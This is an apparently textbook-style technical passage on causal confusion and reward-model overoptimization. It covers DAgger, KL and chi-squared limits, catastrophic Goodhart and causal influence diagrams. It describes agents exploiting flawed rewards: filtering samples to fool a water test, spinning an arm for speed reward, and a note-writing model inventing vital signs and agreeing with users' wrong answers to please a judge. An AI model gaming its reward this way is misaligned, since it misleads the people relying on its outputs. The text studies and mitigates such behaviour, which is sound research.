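For example, suppose an agent guesses whether a person sleeps well and earns 1 point if it is right. An experimenter makes a fraction *q* of people exercise and keeps the rest awake all night. The agent knows *q* but not who is in which group. If *p* is the chance that someone made to exercise sleeps well, a random person sleeps well with probability *qp*, so the agent should guess "well" once *qp* exceeds 0.5. If exercise improves sleep, *p* is 0.8 and the agent should switch its guess at *q* = 0.625. If exercise has no effect, *p* is 0.5 and the agent never gains by switching. Anyone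 who sees the value of *q* at which the agent switches can therefore calculate *p*.

The result also holds approximately for imperfect agents. If the agent may lose up to 0.05 points per guess, a switch at 0.625 shows only that *p* is between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt prove that for small losses, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the loss. This error can hide weak causal effects. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose well after any such intervention.

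The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must do well under every mixture of interventions that change a variable, whether or not the agent can see it, without reference to the others. The best decision must depend on the probabilities in the environment, and the theorem does not hold in a few finely balanced environments. It covers single decisions that do not affect the environment, such as a diagnosis. It does not cover most robot tasks, because a robot's actions change what happens next, though Richens and Everitt expect it can be extended.

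The theorem doesn't cover how a successful agent could learn what it knows. No algorithm could learn the right explanation from the sleep survey alone without further assumptions. Data from a changed environment can help, even if no experimenter made the change. Suppose noise from a new road disturbs people's sleep and they also exercise less. If the noise could affect exercise only through sleep, then sleep must affect exercise. Agents that face only a few kinds of change, such as the app's developers, can manage with less knowledge.

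### Asking the expert about the learner's own situations

In imitation learning, the most direct experiment is to let the learner act and ask the expert what it should have done. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced the standard method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation). *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as behavioural cloning with an interactive loop for collecting data:

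1. The expert performs the task, and the developers train a policy on the recording.
2. The policy performs the task, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the right action.
3. The developers add these labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

The brake-light example shows why this helps. The expert's recording had 1,000 frames, half with a pedestrian, and the learner's pedestrian detector was right 95% of the time. Suppose each new drive also has 1,000 frames, half of them with a pedestrian. The table shows approximate totals after each drive.

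| Training data | Light off: pedestrian / clear | Light on: pedestrian / clear | Rule that fits best |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Expert's recording | 10 / 490 | 490 / 10 | Brake if the light is on |
| Plus first drive | 510 / 990 | 490 / 10 | Brake if the light is on or the detector reports a pedestrian |
| Plus second drive | 510 / 990 | 990 / 510 | Brake if the detector reports a pedestrian |

On the first drive, the car never brakes, and the expert marks 500 frames where it should have. The new policy brakes when the detector first reports a pedestrian, but the car's own brake light then keeps it braking for the rest of the second drive. The expert marks about 500 frames where it should have released the brake. After that, the best rule ignores the light. The calculation is the same whether the detector's errors come from a small network or from fog, because the light no longer depends on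 the road on these drives.

Ross and colleagues prove that with enough rounds, roughly in proportion to *uT*, at least one of the policies satisfies

$$\text{learner's cost} \le \text{expert's cost} + uT\varepsilon + \text{a constant}$$

Here *T* is the number of steps, and *ε* is the lowest average error any single policy could achieve on the states visited in all the rounds. The factor *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the cost is the number of disagreements with the expert, *u* is at most 1, so errors grow in proportion to *T* rather than *T*². If a mistake can be irreversible, like driving off a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the advantage over plain cloning disappears. The proof also assumes a strongly convex training loss, which rules out ordinary neural networks.

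Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a floating track. A person supplied the right steering for about 1,000 frames per lap. More expert laps did not improve plain cloning, because the laps were all alike and never showed how to recover. The kart trained with DAgger almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen.

In a version of Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings never showed how to get free. DAgger's player learned to get free and covered an average of 2,980 units on stages about 4,250 units long. The average rose slightly to 3,030 when the expert kept some control during the early rounds, perhaps because the player then spent less time stuck and met more varied situations.

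The labels can be hard to supply. Spencer and colleagues point out that a person has to give quick commands without seeing their effect, because the learner remains in control. A driver normally corrects the steering by watching how the car responds.

### Finding out which inputs matter

DAgger teaches the right action in each new situation, while de Haan and colleagues use experiments only to find out which inputs the expert responds to. With *n* inputs there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, and they train one network to handle all of them. For each training example, they pick a set at random and replace the inputs outside it with zeros. The network also receives a list of the inputs in the set, so it can distinguish a hidden input from one that happens to be zero. After training, choosing a set gives a policy that uses only those inputs.

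Their confounded version of MountainCar has three inputs: position, velocity and the previous action. That makes eight policies. One way to choose between them is to try them out. Suppose each run loses a point per step until the car reaches the top, up to a limit of 200 steps, and the eight policies score as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Other inputs | Without previous action | With previous action |
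|---|---:|---:|
| None | −200 | −200 |
| Position | −200 | −200 |
| Velocity | −150 | −180 |
| Position and velocity | −110 | −180 |

The method fits a linear model in which including an input raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount. On average, including velocity raises the score by 45 points and including position raises it by 10, while including the previous action lowers it by 25. The method therefore keeps position and velocity and drops the previous action. It does not have to try every set, because after each run it updates the three weights and becomes more likely to pick sets with a high predicted score.

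Alternatively, the developers can run a mixture of the policies, find the states where the policies disagree most, and ask the expert for the right action only in those states. For example, if the car starts rolling left after a push to the right, a policy that copies the last action will push right again, but one that uses velocity may push left. The expert's answer is evidence against every set of inputs that led to the wrong action.

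In MountainCar, 30 trial runs gave an average score of −137, and 20 expert queries gave −140. DAgger needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to earn similar rewards. The comparison favours the first approach because its queries are only used to choose between existing policies. They cannot teach the agent how to recover from a situation missing from the demonstrations.

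Trial runs closed most of the gap between the confounded and original versions of both tasks, and expert queries closed part of it. Both methods found the true causes. But only trial runs worked in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for the game's reward. In Pong, for example, a policy might match the expert in most frames and still miss the ball.

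The method also needs inputs that separate causes from nuisance variables. For the games, another network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. In Pong, changing the numbers the method had rejected altered the misleading digit but left the ball and paddles in place. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs by rotating them, the score fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

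### Randomizing the starting point

A developer who can neither query the expert during training nor measure reward may still be able to choose how each demonstration begins. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) use this control to find misleading inputs. Later in a drive, for example, the driver's earlier actions link the brake light to what is on the road. At the first step, the driver has not yet acted, and placing the cars and pedestrians at random removes any link created by how the scene was set up.

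The method collects expert demonstrations from many random starting states and compresses the images into a few features. For each feature, it looks for a state variable, such as a pedestrian's position, that is statistically related both to the feature at the first step and to something the expert does within the next few steps. If no variable passes both tests, the method hides the feature from the learner. The expert doesn't have to label any of the learner's states, but does have to demonstrate from the random starting states. The developer needs to know the values of the state variables at the start.

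Pfrommer and colleagues prove that with unlimited demonstrations, the method will almost surely not hide a feature that the expert uses. The proof assumes that the causal graph is the same at every step, the expert uses only features caused by the underlying state, and the expert reacts within a known number of steps. The method may still leave some misleading features in place. Randomizing the start never makes this worse, and in some systems it exposes features that ordinary starts would not.

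They tested the method on two simulated tasks with the previous action drawn on the screen. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the colour of a square, green or red, showed the last push. The compressed image had three features, and the method hid the one that encoded the square's colour. In Reacher, a red dot showed the last two torques. Over five runs of each task, the policies clearly beat plain cloning. In CartPole they came close to policies trained on images with the square covered by hand. A gap remained in Reacher, probably because the compressed features did not fully separate the dot from the arm.

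The method would probably not solve the inertia problem in driving, where a policy learns that a stopped car stays stopped. The policy's error is in how it uses the car's speed, and the tests would keep speed as an input because it is part of the state and drivers do respond to it.

### Comparing the agent's own attempts

The counterpart of DAgger for rewards is to have people judge the agent's behavior as it learns. The agent optimizes the current reward model, people compare some of its new attempts, and the developers update the model from those comparisons. When the agent finds a flaw in the reward model, its attempts provide the examples needed to correct it.

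Tien and colleagues tried this with ideal labels from the true reward. They started from their usual recorded comparisons and the policy trained on them. In each round, they took 10 trajectories from the latest policy, compared each with all the original trajectories and with each other, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, test error was very low but the policy still performed poorly.

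They describe the trial as preliminary and do not establish why it failed. One possible reason is that the labels contained little information for their number. With the largest original dataset, of 324 trajectories, the 10 new ones would give 3,285 comparisons per round. But the results of all these comparisons follow from where the 10 trajectories rank among the others, which is about 84 bits of information. The rankings also don't identify which moment or feature made a trajectory bad. In contrast, a lap of the racing game gave DAgger about 1,000 steering corrections, each tied to a particular frame.

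Another possible reason is that each correction may fix only the latest exploit. In the earlier example, the reward is −*d* + 0.01*v*, where *d* is the arm's distance from the target and *v* is its speed. An arm that spins at speed 300, at a distance of 1, scores 2, while a nearly still arm at a distance of 0.1 scores −0.1. Training on a comparison between them will lower the weight on speed, but any weight below 0.003 ranks them correctly. If the new weight is 0.0029 and the arm can reach a speed of 1,000, spinning scores 1.9 and again beats staying nearly still. Training usually pushes the scores further apart than a correct ranking requires, so a real reward model might recover faster.

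Corrections during operation worked better in Guo and colleagues' soft-pad task, but an operator's takeovers helped only when the small network could not see the large model's action. The operator supplied actions instead of comparisons, and the method did not require a learned reward. Tien and colleagues studied different tasks, so comparing the two sets of results cannot show how much the type of feedback matters by itself.

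### Choosing which comparisons to request

If people can judge only a few pairs, developers can choose pairs whose answers are likely to be useful. Hwang and colleagues list three criteria from earlier work. *Information gain* selects the pair expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward the most. *Volume removal* selects the pair whose answer would rule out the most candidate rewards. *Maximum regret* focuses on differences between rewards where a mistake would have serious consequences.

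Suppose a reward model assigns equal probability to a person preferring large cubes and preferring red ones. Asking the person to choose between a large blue cube and a small red one would show which preference they have, but offering a large red cube and a small blue one would not, because they would pick the large red cube either way. If the person cares about exactly one of eight features and the developers can build any pair, three questions are enough, since each can halve the list. Real answers are noisier, and people usually care about several features at once.

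An algorithm that only selects from existing recordings cannot be used to ask the second question if every large cube in those recordings is red. It also has to include colour among the possible explanations. Active selection can even make results worse, as it did in Chen and colleagues' water task when they used it without a full ranking.

For language models, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend targeted interventions on the features of answers. Their example is work-related questions, which tend to get formal answers. If every such answer is formal, no one can tell from the data whether people want formality or just accept it. Developers could request an informal answer to one of these questions and have people compare it with the formal one.

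### Asking for reasons

People can also explain their choices. Asking for a reason does not change any feature of what they are judging, so it is not an intervention, but it can provide some of the same information. In ReCouPLe, the method by Hwang and colleagues, let φ, θ and ψ be the vectors for the trajectory, the task description and the reason. The reward is the product φ·θ, which splits into a part along the reason and a remainder:

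$$\phi \cdot \theta = \phi_{\parallel} \cdot \theta + \phi_{\perp} \cdot \theta, \qquad \phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\psi \cdot \psi}\,\psi$$

Suppose the reason is "the cube is larger", with ψ = (1, 0), and the task vector θ is (0.6, 0.8). Before training is complete, the network represents the large red cube as (2, 1) and the small blue one as (1, 0), with colour in the second coordinate. Their rewards are 2.0 and 0.6. Size accounts for 0.6 of the difference and colour for 0.8. If the colours are swapped, the small red cube scores 1.4 and the large blue one only 1.2. ReCouPLe penalizes the square of the colour difference, here 0.64. If training reduces that difference to zero, the rewards differ only because of size, and the large cube scores higher in either colour.

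This separation matters more than supplying reasons. In the two-task cube test, a model that only learned to predict the reasons alongside the preferences ranked 62.0% of the colour-swapped pairs correctly, barely better than a model with no reasons. Replacing the single stock phrase with 16 paraphrases raised ReCouPLe's accuracy from 82.0% to 86.7%.

A strict penalty can be too severe when people have several reasons for their choices. Another version of ReCouPLe allows the remainder to differ, as long as the part explained by the reason differs more. Hwang and colleagues tested both versions on pushing tasks where the background colour predicted the better trajectory in training but not in the test:

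| Reward model | Push | Push around a wall |
|---|---:|---:|
| No reasons | 23.3% | 11.3% |
| Reasons, strict penalty | 71.3% | 76.0% |
| Reasons, looser penalty | 79.3% | 90.0% |

The program that supplied these reasons favoured the components of the true reward that had contributed most to the winner's lead. People may not know why they prefer something, and may give an acceptable reason instead of the real one. For example, someone who likes an answer because it flatters them could say they like it because it is clear. Hwang and colleagues suggest asking for reasons only where they are likely to be most informative, which would reduce the effort required but not the risk of inaccurate reasons.

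### What decides whether an experiment helps

New labels help only if the judge can see whether the goal was met. Suppose the water company's agent has spent all its effort filtering samples, and the company collects as many new records as it had before. If the judge sees only the test reports, the filtered samples look excellent and the new labels reinforce the mistake. If someone instead measures the water itself and records the filtering, the fitted reward becomes 0.8(P − T), as in the earlier table, and filtering no longer increases the reward.

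If someone measures the water but nobody records the filtering, the best linear reward has a slope of about 0.004 instead of 0.8, and filtering still looks three times as good as cleaning. A more flexible reward could learn that test results near 30 come with ordinary water, but the agent could then filter just enough to get a result of 3, which in the old records meant clean water. The learner therefore needs the right inputs as well as an accurate label. In the trials by Tien and colleagues, even a judge who saw the goal perfectly was not enough. An agent that can influence the judge adds a further problem.

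The experiment also has to vary the features that the learner confuses. In the brake-light example, the car does this just by driving, because its braking controls the light. A robot's movements do not always vary the relevant features, so Ngui and colleagues had to move the laptop itself.

An experimenter does not need to test every combination of features. If each of twenty features appears in a random half of the trials, every trial provides evidence about all twenty. De Haan and colleagues' linear model relies on the same idea. The model works well when the features' effects roughly add up, but it can fail when features matter only in combination. In Itch Scratching, for example, randomly varying one of the three conditions for a scratch reveals little if the robot rarely meets the other two.

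Some experiments are too dangerous to run. De Haan and colleagues propose trial runs partly because an expert driver cannot safely demonstrate what to do in every emergency. But if the first trials choose sets of inputs at random, half of them will use a policy that does not have pedestrians among its inputs. DAgger's first drive is also dangerous, because the car brakes only when its brake light is already on and so never stops. A simulator avoids the danger if it reproduces the relevant causes, and an expert with a second brake pedal reduces it on the road.

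Many experiments are easy to run with language models, because a person can compare two answers without acting on either. These comparisons are enough to learn what people approve of, but learning whether advice works requires someone to follow it, and that kind of experiment can lead to deaths, as CAST did.

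## Keeping the agent close to the data

Developers can also leave a flawed reward model unchanged and limit how far the agent moves from the situations in the model's training data. If the model makes few errors in those situations, an agent that stays close to them has few errors to exploit.

### How far an error can grow

Let *p(s)* be the share of the data in which situation *s* occurs, *q(s)* the share of the agent's time in *s*, and *e(s)* the size of the reward model's error there. Suppose no situation becomes more than *C* times as likely as it was in the data, so q(s) ≤ C p(s) everywhere. Then

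$$\sum_s q(s)\,e(s) \;\le\; C \sum_s p(s)\,e(s)$$

The agent's average error is therefore at most *C* times the average error in the data. If that average is 0.01 and *C* is 50, the agent's average error is at most 0.5.

An agent can reach this limit. The earlier reward model, which gave 1% of outcomes a score of 1 instead of 0, has an average error of 0.01. The agent can make those outcomes 50 times as common, so they become half of the outcomes it produces and the model's average error rises to 0.5.

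The bound can still show that a policy has improved. The learned reward is off by at most 0.5 for the new policy and 0.01 for the old one, so if it rises by 0.6, the true reward has risen by at least 0.09.

*Best-of-n sampling*, used in the tests of Crome and CARP, picks the highest-scoring of *n* answers. This keeps C low automatically. An answer can win only if it is among the *n*, so its probability rises at most *n*-fold. With 50 answers, C is at most 50, relative to what the model wrote before.

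### What the KL penalty measures

Reinforcement learning has no such cap, so developers usually subtract a penalty from the learned reward. The penalty is a weight β times the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the trained policy π and the original model π₀:

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, over the outputs the trained policy produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. If every output the agent produces has become 50 times as likely, the divergence is ln 50, or about 3.9 nats.

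A small KL divergence does not ensure a small C, because an average can stay small while one ratio becomes enormous. Suppose an agent behaves as before 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time gives one answer that the original model would produce once in a trillion attempts. That answer has become ten billion times as likely, but the divergence is only 0.22 nats. Choosing the better of two answers from the original model produces a similar divergence, 0.19 nats, but at most doubles any answer's probability.

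### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as the divergence grows. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the large one.

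The true score first rose and then fell, while the learned score kept rising. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the true score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α and β are constants fitted to each reward model, and this β is not the penalty weight. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the best-of-*n* score would peak at d = 2.5, which means choosing among about 1,400 answers. At d = 5, the gain would be back to zero. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

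Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better true scores. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the true score at any given divergence and had the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this could depend on their settings. In their experiments, reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-*n* sampling to achieve the same gain, so an amount of divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for another.

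Later work found the same pattern without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula from reinforcement learning to results from methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgments as the true score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

The 2022 study had no clear rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. If true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a policy trained on *M* comparisons with a divergence of at most *K* nats can gain no more than

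$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and the best of *m* random draws improves only with the square root of ln *m*. If *p* is 0.01, then 10,000 comparisons justify a budget of about 5.3 nats, and a million justify about 9.9. A hundred times as much data raises the ceiling on the gain from 3.3 to 4.5 standard deviations.

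In tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best true score grew roughly in proportion to the square root of log *M*. For the smallest reward model, this relationship explained 99.2% of the variation. Growth in proportion to log *M* fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, while growth in proportion to *M* explained 57.1%. A 70-billion-parameter model supplied the labels. The tests selected or reweighted existing answers without training a policy.

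The formula gives a ceiling but does not explain the decline. Aouad and colleagues construct a case to show that the ceiling can nearly be reached. In that case, the learned reward equals the average true reward given the data, so optimizing it further never does harm on average. Real reward models do not satisfy this equality.

### Rare outputs with huge errors

The gap between a small average and a large ratio matters most when a few outputs have very large errors. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the learned rewards for the original model's outputs have a heavy tail, some policies get an arbitrarily high average learned reward with almost no KL divergence from that model.

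Suppose the original model's average learned reward is 0, and an agent produces outputs with a reward above *t* in a share 5/*t* of cases. This adds about 5 or more to its average reward, however large *t* is. The cost depends on how rare such outputs were before:

| Threshold *t* | Share of outputs above *t* | Divergence if the old share was 1/*t*³ (heavy tail) | Divergence if it was e^(−*t*) (light tail) |
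|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 5% | 0.49 | 4.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.072 | 4.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0.00014 | 5.00 |

In the last row, the agent with the heavy-tailed reward behaves like the original model in all but five cases in a million. Its learned reward has risen by 5, but its true reward must be about the same as before, unless those few cases are extremely good or bad.

The theorem shows only that these policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, then gradually relaxing the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

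Tests on two open reward models gave results mostly consistent with light-tailed reward distributions. The tests also included a search for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring input 1% of the time would have added over 13 nats of divergence and less than 0.03 of reward, so the divergence penalty would have ruled it out.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that the true score fell in the 2022 experiments because the errors depended on the true reward. Light tails alone do not explain the fall. Suppose the learned reward is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for mediocre ones. The highest learned rewards then go mostly to mediocre outputs whose errors happen to be large and positive, even if the noise has a light tail and averages zero.

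Limiting the range of the learned reward removes the heavy tail. The policy that exactly maximizes reward minus penalty multiplies each output's old probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.25, no output can become more than e⁴, or about 55, times as likely. But a limit can distort the goal. For example, an agent that trades shares would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one if both received the minimum reward.

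### Limiting states instead of actions

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that the usual penalty compares the actions two policies choose in each state, even though small differences in those actions can add up to very different states. In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. One policy gave only slightly less insulin at each step than the original policy did, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

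They therefore limit changes in *occupancy*, the share of time the agent spends in each combination of state and action. They also replace KL with the *chi-squared divergence* χ², which is the average of the ratio itself over the agent's own situations, minus 1. In the one-in-a-trillion example, the KL divergence is 0.22, but χ² is about 100 million.

If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of *r* under the original policy, then

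$$\frac{\text{true gain}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\text{proxy gain}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where each σ is the standard deviation of that reward under the original policy. With a correlation of 0.9 and a χ² of 1, a proxy gain of 1 standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least 0.63. If χ² is 10, the proxy has to gain about 1.4 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any improvement.

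The table shows true rewards in three simulations (higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands).

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL limit on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| χ² limit on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

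Every limit prevented the disasters in the second row, but in the last two tasks a limit on actions barely improved on the original policy. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer who cannot measure the true reward cannot choose the strength that way.

For a chatbot that gives a single reply, limiting actions and limiting occupancy are equivalent. They differ when a language model works over several turns or uses tools, because its earlier actions affect the situations it encounters later.

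### When the limit is also a learned function

Developers can't calculate the occupancy ratio directly in a complex task, so they estimate it with a *discriminator*, a classifier like the one Tien and colleagues used to measure how far their agents had moved from the training data.

They also tried a penalty. They trained the discriminator in advance, multiplied its estimate of the divergence by a weight between 0.01 and 10, and subtracted the result from the learned reward. None of the weights helped, and the robots did even worse than without the penalty. The discriminator was another learned function that the agent could exploit. It could be wrong about situations missing from its training data, so the agent could look for unfamiliar situations that the discriminator rated as familiar.

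In that experiment, the discriminator stayed fixed while the agent learned. Laidlaw and colleagues alternate between training the policy and retraining the discriminator, so a new exploit should soon count as unfamiliar. Retraining probably explains part of the difference in results, but the two studies also used different tasks and rewards, and neither compared fixed and retrained discriminators.

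### Moving the data towards the agent

The ratio in the basic bound also falls if developers collect more data where the agent is likely to go. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to decide which outputs experts should label. The developers have a cheap judge, usually a language model, and can afford a few expert labels to correct it before training the agent.

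The loss from optimizing the corrected judge instead of the true reward is at most

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\, C\, v$$

where λ is the strength of optimization (the inverse of the penalty weight) and *v* is the variance of the judge's remaining error over the distribution from which the labelled outputs came. *C* is now the largest ratio between an output's probability under an optimized model and its chance of selection for labelling. The optimized models in question are those trained on the corrected judge, the true reward or any mixture of the two.

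Nobody knows in advance what those models will produce, so *envelope sampling* takes the highest probability that any plausible optimized model would give each output, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose one plausible model produces outputs X, Y and Z with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another with 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The highest values are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, so X and Y each get 47% of the labels and Z gets 6%. C is then 1.7, compared with 8 if the labels came only from the first model's outputs.

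In practice, developers sample outputs from a model optimized against the uncorrected judge and are more likely to keep the rarer ones. In one experiment, a small language model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded notes that included vital signs, such as blood pressure, so it overrated notes that invented them. Another language model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes.

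| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the harm, but quality barely improved. A language model assessed the notes, which physicians would normally do.

The second experiment used trivia questions where the user had stated a wrong answer and the judge rewarded agreement. The original model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and optimizing against the uncorrected judge raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on ordinary answers left the rate above 33%, while using 256 labels from envelope sampling lowered it to 2.1%. Wrong answers were rare in the model's ordinary output, so most of the labels on that output went to answers the judge already scored correctly.

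The method assumes that the true reward and the corrected judge are both fairly close to the original judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues say developers usually cannot verify this assumption. The trivia experiment also allowed only two answers to each question, far fewer than a language model normally has.

### How much optimization a flawed proxy can bear

Marklund and colleagues argue that limited optimization can make a poor proxy useful. They limit optimization by penalizing KL divergence from a set of baseline policies. When optimization pressure is low, the agent slightly favours the baseline policies with higher proxy scores. This helps if those policies also tend to have higher true rewards.

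Suppose two baseline policies are almost equally common. One has a proxy score of 1 and a true reward of 0.6, and the other has a proxy score of 0 and a true reward of 0.4. A third policy, with a baseline frequency of one in 100,000, has a proxy score of 10 and a true reward of −1. With no optimization, the average true reward is 0.50. It rises to 0.52 at an optimization pressure of 0.5, then falls to 0.38 at a pressure of 1. At a pressure of 2, it is almost −1 because the agent nearly always chooses the third policy.

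The theorem does not guarantee that every proxy has a safe level of pressure, or provide a way to find one. Marklund and colleagues name staying close to a base policy and stopping training early as two common ways to limit pressure in practice.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization. The example supports their first claim, because a thousand randomly chosen policies would probably not include the harmful one. But developers can set a cautious limit without knowing where the breaking point is. The chi-squared bound provides one if they can estimate the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the original policy.

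### What the limit costs

Limiting exploitation also limits improvement. If the best behaviour appears once in 1,000 records, an agent with a C of 50 can produce it at most 5% of the time. In the model used by Aouad and colleagues, a budget of 2 nats allows a gain of at most 2 standard deviations, even if the reward is perfect.

The effect of keeping the agent close to the data depends on what the original policy already does. In the traffic and glucose simulations, the best policies limited in this way achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward produced. In the pandemic simulation, the best achieved only about a fifth, with a score of −10.24.

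Staying close to the data also does not teach the reward model which features are causes. Suppose 2% of the answers in a dataset are long without being thorough, and the reward model favours length. If C is 50, the agent can produce only answers of this kind, since 50 times 2% is 100%.

The limit also has to cover the right variables. Suppose the water company penalizes KL divergence in its test results. Cleaning the reservoir by 1 unit and filtering every sample by 1 unit both raise every result by 1, which gives a divergence of 0.4 nats. Filtering takes a third of the effort, so the agent filters. If the company also records the filtering and includes it in the penalty, any filtering makes the divergence infinite, because the old records contain none, so the agent cleans the reservoir instead. But the reward has not changed, so if the company lifts the limit to let the agent try something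 new, filtering will again look three times as good as cleaning.

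## Reading incentives from causal influence diagrams

The water company can change what the agent maximizes instead of limiting the agent. A *causal influence diagram*, which is a causal graph with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and for what it maximizes, helps the company compare objectives before training anything. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) point out in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* that different training methods can lead to different diagrams, so designers can use the diagrams to look for methods with fewer harmful incentives. More recently, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalize the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

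### Nodes, arrows and policies

*Chance nodes* are ordinary variables, such as the cleanliness of a reservoir. *Decision nodes* are the agent's choices, and *utility nodes* are the quantities whose expected total it maximizes. An arrow into a chance or utility node marks a direct cause. An arrow into a decision node is an *information link*, meaning the agent observes that variable before it chooses.

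Chance and utility nodes have equations, like the nodes of any causal graph. A decision node has none until the agent adopts a policy, which assigns an action to each possible set of observations. The policy then serves as the node's equation, and the diagram becomes an ordinary causal model in which designers can calculate the effect of any intervention.

In the water company's diagram, the agent's effort can reach the reward by two routes:

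$$\text{effort} \to V \to P \to \text{reward} \qquad\qquad \text{effort} \to T \to P \to \text{reward}$$

The agent can clean the reservoir (V) or filter the sample (T), and both raise the test result (P). A simpler diagram would leave out T and draw an arrow directly from effort to P. The reward is the utility node. People care about V, but it is only a chance node on one of the two routes to P.

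### Three incentives and their tests

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al., 2021) defines several incentives for diagrams with a single decision and gives a graphical test for each.

A variable has *value of information* if the agent could get more utility by observing it before deciding. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, uses the example of Mr Jones, who decides each morning whether to water his lawn. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and he gains 1 point for watering on a dry day and loses 1 for watering on a rainy day. Without a forecast, he averages 0 whatever he does. With a perfect forecast, he waters only on dry days and averages 0.5. Knowing whether his newspaper has arrived doesn't improve his average, so that variable has no value of information.

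To test whether a variable that the decision does not affect has value of information, we first add an information link from it to the decision. The variable has no value of information if the decision and the agent's other observations block every path between it and the utility nodes that the decision affects. The rules for blocking are the same as in the back-door criterion. The forecast can have value because the weather affects both the forecast and the grass. The newspaper has none because its only path to the grass runs through the decision.

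A variable has a *response incentive* if, under every optimal policy, some intervention on it would change the decision. We test for this by deleting the information links from observations that have no value and checking whether a chain of arrows still leads from the variable to the decision. One such chain runs from the weather through the forecast to the sprinkler, so Mr Jones has a response incentive on the weather.

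Response incentives can be desirable, as when a machine responds to its off switch, or harmful. Everitt and colleagues describe a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their diagram, race affects which school an applicant attends, the school affects the applicant's education and later grades, and gender has no effect on grades. The predictor has a response incentive on race because changing an applicant's race would change their school and therefore the prediction. But race has no value of information, because it would not improve predictions that already use the school.

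If the university withholds the school, the predictor can no longer respond to race, but observing race or something correlated with it would now improve its predictions. Removing one proxy for race can therefore make other proxies more useful.

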